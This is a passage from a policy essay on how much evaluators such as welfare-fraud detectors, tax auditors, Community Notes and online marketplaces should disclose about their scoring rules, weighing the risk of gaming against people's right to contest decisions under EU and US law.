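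Neither group needed the source code for this. Both were also trying to remove notes, which a higher threshold makes easier. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) explain that the algorithm keeps updating a note's status after displaying it, so new ratings can cause the note to be taken down. In the simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), hostile raters making up 5% to 20% of all raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted. The algorithm also held back many helpful notes when no hostile raters were involved.

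Secrecy might have stopped the more sophisticated attack. Selvam and colleagues assume that studying the algorithm takes almost no effort, but only because X publishes the ratings. Without them, a manipulator would have far less to learn from. But secrecy would have done little against five people voting together, and it would have made them harder for journalists to find.

### When to publish

An evaluator that re-tunes can publish each new set of parameters at once, publish it only after retiring it, rotate among several sets, or draw parameters at random. The numerical example shows how much this choice matters for a threshold. The middle three rows of the table use the eight thresholds from the cycle above, and the figures are averages per round.

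| Policy | What violators do | Honest subjects flagged | Violators missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a fixed threshold of 2 | Aim just below 2 | 225 | 69 |
| Change the threshold every round and publish it at once | Aim just below the new threshold | 217 | 72 |
| Change it every round and publish it after use | Aim just below the last threshold | 217 | 22 |
| The same | Aim 0.1 lower than that | 217 | 61 |
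| Draw a threshold between 1.5 and 2.5 for each file and publish the range | Lower their scores by 1.5 | 270 | 68 |

Changing a threshold achieves nothing by itself if the evaluator announces each change in advance. Delaying publication helps a great deal against violators who rely on the last published threshold, but much less once they notice that the threshold usually falls by 0.1 and allow for it. The delay also harms honest subjects, since someone who scores 1.8 every year would be flagged in two years out of eight for no reason they could discover at the time. Shao and colleagues showed that subjects who go by past rules can also make it harder for an evaluator to learn.

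Retired audit draws and exam questions reveal almost nothing about their replacements, so publishing them works much better than publishing the retired weights of a fraud score. Before publishing old weights, an evaluator could test how much they reveal about the new detector by asking someone who has only those weights to evade it.

Rotating thresholds has a similar weakness. If an evaluator alternates between thresholds of 1.9 and 2, violators can aim below 1.9 every time, and the evaluator still misses 66 of them. Rotating among features may work better, because a violator then has to disguise every feature at once. But dropping an old check completely is risky. In the spam experiment, spammers went back to words the filter had started to trust again.

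Random selection remains the most effective policy after publication, provided that violators can't easily protect themselves against every possible draw. It fails for a threshold drawn at random between 1.5 and 2.5, because one large reduction in the score protects a violator against nearly every threshold in that range. It works better for choosing which Community Notes users to ask, because a manipulator would need enough accounts to make up a large part of any sample.

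An evaluator can also release different parts at different times. X publishes its code but holds back ratings for 48 hours, so a manipulator can't follow a contested note's score as the votes come in. A note's status becomes final after two weeks. If X held back the ratings until then, nobody could use them to manipulate that note, but journalists would get them too late to expose a campaign while it could still be stopped.

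## What the people being judged may learn and what only auditors see

With a threshold of 2, the detector in the numerical example flags about 225 honest people and 84 violators for every 10,000 subjects. Secrecy is hardest on those 225. They know the suspicion is wrong, but if they can't find out what it is based on, they can only deny it in general terms. Publishing the rule doesn't solve this by itself. NeurIPS published the Pangram score cut-offs it had used to reject position papers, but authors normally had no right to appeal.

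### Contesting one decision and evading the next

A person contesting a flag needs to know which facts the evaluator used, which counted most, and how often such flags are wrong, while a violator trying to avoid the next flag needs to know which features are easy to change, how far to change them, and in what combination.

Suppose a claimant corrected their pre-filled income and a specialist unit approved the corrections, but nobody recorded the approval. If the corrections were large enough to count in Cnaf's model, the claimant's score will be too high. To put this right, the claimant only needs to know that Cnaf counted the corrections as unreviewed. They don't need to know that corrections count only above a cut-off of 150 euros a month, which a fraudster could use to stay below it.

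One common kind of explanation serves both purposes. It tells people how different facts would have changed the result. Suppose a detector adds up weighted features, and a flagged person learns, for each feature i, the reduction dᵢ that would have been enough on its own to avoid the flag. If they lower the features by r₁, r₂ and so on, they will escape when

r₁/d₁ + r₂/d₂ + … + rₖ/dₖ > 1

For example, if lowering one feature by 10 or another by 4 would have been enough to avoid a flag, so would lowering the first by 5 and the second by 2.5, because 5/10 + 2.5/4 is more than 1. The explanation contains no weights, but it reveals the whole boundary between flagged and unflagged files, at least when the features can take any value.

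An evaluator could limit this by answering questions only about facts the person disputes. Someone with payslips showing that their recorded income is wrong could learn whether the right figure would have removed the flag. Anyone trying to map the rule this way would need evidence of a new error for every question. This wouldn't help honest people who are unusual but have no errors in their records. They need a staff member who will look at the whole case and knows how often the detector is wrong.

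The consequence of a flag also matters. If staff use a score only to choose which files to check, an honest person can clear themselves by proving that their declaration was true, whatever their score. They still can't tell whether the evaluator unfairly picks people like them, because that takes data about many people. But if the score itself leads to a refusal, it is the only evidence against them.

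### A refused phone contract

The leading European case on explanations, the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically. It sent her a score that suggested very good credit and told her it had given certain data about her equal weight, but claimed the rest was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she was entitled to more. The agency gave her nothing further, and Vienna's city authorities declined to enforce the ruling because they thought the agency had already done enough.

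She went back to court, where an expert concluded that she needed the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the exact ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what it told her. These disclosures would have given someone trying to manipulate a score nearly all the information they needed.

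The EU judges set a different standard. Under the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, people subject to a fully automated decision can demand an explanation of how the company actually used their data, clear enough for them to contest the result. A complex formula isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The company doesn't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm, and the judges suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. The judges weighed trade secrets and other people's privacy, but didn't consider gaming or how much such answers can reveal about a simple rule.

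A company that wants to withhold something as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The judges ruled out an Austrian provision that generally refused access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A credit agency may therefore be able to keep its weights from customers, but not from the authority or court, which can also compare the explanation with the rule the company used. The Austrian case needed such a check because the customer's score contradicted the refusal.

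The judgment helps people flagged by fraud offices less than it helps borrowers. The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, and Cnaf maintains that its staff decide whom to check. But the same court held in 2023, in a case about Schufa, that a score can itself count as an automated decision if its recipient relies on it heavily. La Quadrature du Net's evidence that Cnaf staff check almost everyone in the top 1% might support a similar argument. Governments can also restrict the right by legislation if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and preserves the essence of the right.

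### A welfare-fraud model that nobody could check

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine different agencies' data on subjects such as work, tax and housing, and to report people or companies that seemed worth investigating for fraud. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), a risk report could stay on file for up to two years. Officials did not tell people there was a report about them unless they asked.

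The government refused to publish the risk models. The responsible minister, Tamara van Ark, warned that potential offenders could adapt their behaviour, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*. AlgorithmWatch objects that many of the factors were already known or easy to guess. In 2018 the party D66 drafted a motion to publish the algorithms or, if that was impossible, to have experts audit them. Van Ark strongly advised against it, and the motion never came to a vote.

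Civil-rights groups, a trade union and two writers sued the government, and in February 2020 the court struck down the legislation behind SyRI. The judges found SyRI's use too opaque and too hard to verify to justify the intrusion into people's private lives under the European Convention on Human Rights. Human Rights Watch (2020) reports that the government refused, even at the hearing, to give meaningful information about how SyRI drew its conclusions, and that the judges were not persuaded that it had to keep the model's workings secret. Privacy First, one of the groups that sued, notes that the ruling is final because the government did not appeal.

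The ruling doesn't require every fraud model to be public. The judges objected to the lack of verification as well as the lack of transparency, and the audit that D66 proposed might have met part of that objection without telling offenders anything. The government refused both publication and an audit, so it could offer the court little besides its own assurances.

The current French dispute over Cnaf's score also concerns the old model, which Cnaf was still trying to keep secret after publishing its replacement. The new code is useful to claimants whom Cnaf selects from now on, but someone it checked in 2025 can't use that code to find out why they were selected. Cnaf could give such people the facts and main reasons behind their own old scores, and show the judges the complete old model in private. A fraudster would learn much less from this than from the new model's published code.

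### Secrecy in American law

In the United States, agencies have more room to refuse. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but its exemption 7(E), quoted in a court opinion on FindLaw, protects certain law-enforcement records. Agencies may withhold investigative techniques and procedures, as well as guidelines whose disclosure "could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law".

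Courts disagree about whether that last condition also applies to techniques, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's guide to the act. If it doesn't, an agency can hide a technique without making any argument about gaming, so it matters whether something counts as a technique or a guideline. The department gives instructions on how to investigate suspected tax evaders as an example of a technique. An order to pursue only people who owe more than $100,000 would look more like a guideline. By that logic, an agency might have to justify hiding a detector's threshold but not its weights, even though citizens have at least as much reason to ask about the weights.

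Under a provision still in the U.S. Code in February 2026, no law requires the government to disclose the standards it uses to select tax returns for audit, or the data behind them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. Congress added this rule while a dispute over the release of government computer tapes was before the Supreme Court, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. In the IRS's *Scores Used to Flag Returns for Audit Not Subject to Disclosure* (2019), a lawyer for the agency advised that the rule also covers individual scores, so the agency could withhold a return's score from an opponent in a lawsuit without claiming any other legal privilege.

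The test for tax audits seems stricter than the one in exemption 7(E), because disclosure has to do serious harm, not merely create a risk. But the official who applies it heads the department that wants the secrecy. In disputes about 7(E), judges can provide an outside check by reading the withheld text in private. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit (2024) says it had required a trial judge to do this with redacted parts of the tax agency's manual.

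An honest taxpayer can pass an audit with receipts, without knowing the score. The American rules do the most harm when the formula selects some groups too often, because no taxpayer can discover this from their own case.

### Main parameters without the details

The European Union tried to define the line between useful and dangerous disclosure in its 2019 regulation on how online platforms treat the businesses that use them. Platforms and sellers are in much the same position as evaluators and subjects, because sellers have a strong incentive to manipulate their search rankings.

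Under Article 5, online marketplaces must state the main parameters that determine their rankings and explain why these matter more than others. Search engines must publish a similar description and keep it up to date. Neither has to disclose its algorithms, or any information that would "with reasonable certainty" allow someone to deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results. This test is harder to meet than the one American agencies face under exemption 7(E), which requires at most a reasonable expectation of risk. The regulation's preamble adds that commercial interests never justify withholding the main parameters.

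Under Article 4, a marketplace that suspends a seller must also give the seller the specific facts behind the decision and the ground in its terms that it relied on. The seller can respond through a complaints procedure. There is an exception for sellers who have repeatedly broken the terms. Everyone learns roughly what counts, but the marketplace can keep the exact formula secret.

The regulation may soon change. The European Commission proposed repealing it as part of a package to simplify digital law. The proposal would end the ranking rule immediately but keep the rules on suspensions and complaints until the end of 2032. One objection, published on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's site for official documents, was that national authorities play a crucial role in handling complaints about ranking. In April 2026 the presidency of the Council, where the member states negotiate,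 suggested keeping Article 5, the ranking rule, indefinitely (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026), and it maintained that position in June (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital)*, 2026).

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. That position would repeal only parts of the regulation, and the European Parliament still had to settle its own before talks could begin, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Article 5 therefore remains in force for now.

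### Talbert's case for audit access

Eli Talbert, a data scientist at the US Special Operations Command, thinks lawmakers too often treat disclosure to regulators and disclosure to the people being judged as the same thing. In The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires*, from June 2026, he argues that disclosing a system's criteria to its subjects is risky when three conditions hold:

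- The subjects have strong incentives to beat the system.
- They have the technical ability to work out how inputs affect decisions.
- There is a gap between what the algorithm measures and the outcome it is meant to achieve.

When all three hold, he would give the details only to regulators, auditors and qualified researchers. Subjects would still learn that an algorithm was involved and what general kinds of information it used, and they would have a meaningful way to challenge the result. He offers the US Census Bureau's research data centres as a model. Researchers there can study sensitive data in a secure environment, but the bureau doesn't release the data to the public.

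Talbert's examples show that people game scores, but not that publishing the formulas would have made the gaming much worse. He cites the industries that help people raise their credit scores and their websites' search rankings. These industries grew from general knowledge and experiment, even though lenders and search engines have generally kept their exact formulas secret.

His second condition can also count for or against disclosure. Subjects who can already work out how a detector treats different inputs gain least from being told. Disclosure most helps people who have the incentive but lack the skill, provided they can easily change the inputs. Cofone and Strandburg emphasise this last factor, which Talbert leaves out. A tax adviser with thousands of clients may already know roughly what triggers an audit, but publishing the formula would let anyone with tax software know exactly.

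The third condition holds to some degree for nearly every detector, since an evaluator that could observe fraud directly wouldn't need one. A regulator therefore has to decide how large the gap must be to count. If any gap counts, the test will favour secrecy wherever people have the incentive and skill to evade the detector.

### Whether auditors will act

The value of audit access depends on the auditors, who may lack the expertise to understand a detector or the will to confront the agency that runs it. Public disclosure lets journalists, associations and the people affected intervene when auditors do nothing.

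Some evidence supports this worry. The European rules on platforms lay dormant for most of their first six years, according to BDK Advokati's *P2B Regulation has teeth*. Then in November 2025 the Italian regulator ordered an online marketplace to change its terms, and by the end of January 2026 Booking had changed its own terms to meet a French deadline. In the Austrian credit case, which concerned a contract for 10 euros a month, the data protection authority sided with the customer, but another public body wouldn't enforce the result. More than five years passed between the first court ruling and the judgment in Luxembourg.

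Oversight can also make a system more closed. In 2005 Dutch officials began a project that compared benefit claimants' living arrangements with their water consumption in 65 municipalities. The Hague District Court recounts that the data protection authority criticised how they linked the records. The investigation service responded by creating a separate environment for the work, which became known as the "black box". SyRI grew out of this kind of work, and campaigners, not the authority, eventually defeated it in court.

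Talbert replies that making operating criteria public only shifts enforcement to people who aren't accountable for the outcome. He would instead let independent auditors inspect proprietary models, give individuals stronger rights to challenge decisions, and make evaluators report significant differences between groups to the regulator. His approach is better for information that is dangerous to publish, such as exact cut-offs, but weaker for everything else, because people would have to wait for institutions that may take years to build. La Quadrature du Net was able to notice which variables raised a claimant's score even though it wasn't accountable for Cnaf's error rates.

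It would help if the auditors included outsiders, such as university researchers and associations that represent the people being judged. A regulator, not the evaluator, would have to choose them. They would have to keep the parameters secret but could publish their conclusions without the evaluator's approval. Each additional auditor makes a leak more likely, so the regulator might let them run the detector on its own computers without taking a copy away.

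### What auditors need to see

The source code is not enough. To find out whether a detector is accurate and fair, an auditor also needs:

- Every version of the rule, with its weights, thresholds and dates of use.
- A way to run the detector on invented files, so as to change one fact at a time.
- Records of what staff did with the scores, including any flags they ignored.
- Results from random checks of people the detector did not flag.
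- Subjects' age, sex and other protected characteristics, which the evaluator may not collect.
- The explanations that the evaluator sent to subjects, for comparison with the rule.

An auditor needs many random checks to detect unfairness. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2.3% of honest people in general but 4.6% of those in a group that makes up 5% of the population. An auditor would need data on roughly 670 honest members of that group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 82% of Cnaf's 6,000 random checks a year find no overpayment of the kind sought, so they would cover about 250 honest members of the group. The auditor would therefore need nearly three years of checks, and no claimant could detect the difference alone.

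This is also why Talbert's reporting duty needs adjusting. He would have evaluators report statistically significant differences. With a million honest people in each of two groups, a difference between 2.30% and 2.35% would be significant although it hardly matters, while with 200 in each, a difference between 2% and 5% would not be significant. Evaluators should report every group's rate with its margin of error and let the auditor judge which differences are serious.

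### What evaluators can publish safely

Talbert would send reports of group differences to regulators but not to the public. This seems too cautious for false positive rates. Learning that a detector wrongly flags 4.6% of honest single parents doesn't help them commit fraud, but it helps a wrongly flagged parent to be believed. Miss rates broken down by type of fraud, however, should go only to auditors, because they would show violators which type is least likely to be caught.

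Evaluators can also publish the outcomes of appeals, although these are easy to misread. Suppose that 45 of the 225 honest people flagged in the numerical example appeal and 40 of them win, while 25 of the 84 flagged violators appeal and all lose. Then 57% of appeals succeed, but only 13% of all flags are overturned. Neither figure is close to the share of flagged people who are honest, which is 73%. Evaluators should therefore publish the numbers of flags, appeals and successful appeals together, along with the results of their random checks.

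The dates when the evaluator changed the rule are among the safest things to publish. With them, a flagged person knows which version to ask about, and journalists can check whether complaints rose after a change. A violator learns only that older information may be out of date. If revealing even that is too risky during an attack, the evaluator can publish the date afterwards. The European platform regulation has a comparable exception. Marketplaces must normally give sellers at least 15 days' notice of new terms, unless they must change them to deal with a sudden danger such as fraud.

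Along with each date, the evaluator could publish a hash of the complete rule, as PeerBench's validators do with their test questions. It would first need to add a long random number to the file containing the rule, because someone could otherwise guess a simple rule by trying different thresholds until the hash matched. If a dispute reached court years later, the evaluator could give the file privately to the judge, who could use the published hash to confirm that it contained the rule recorded at the time.
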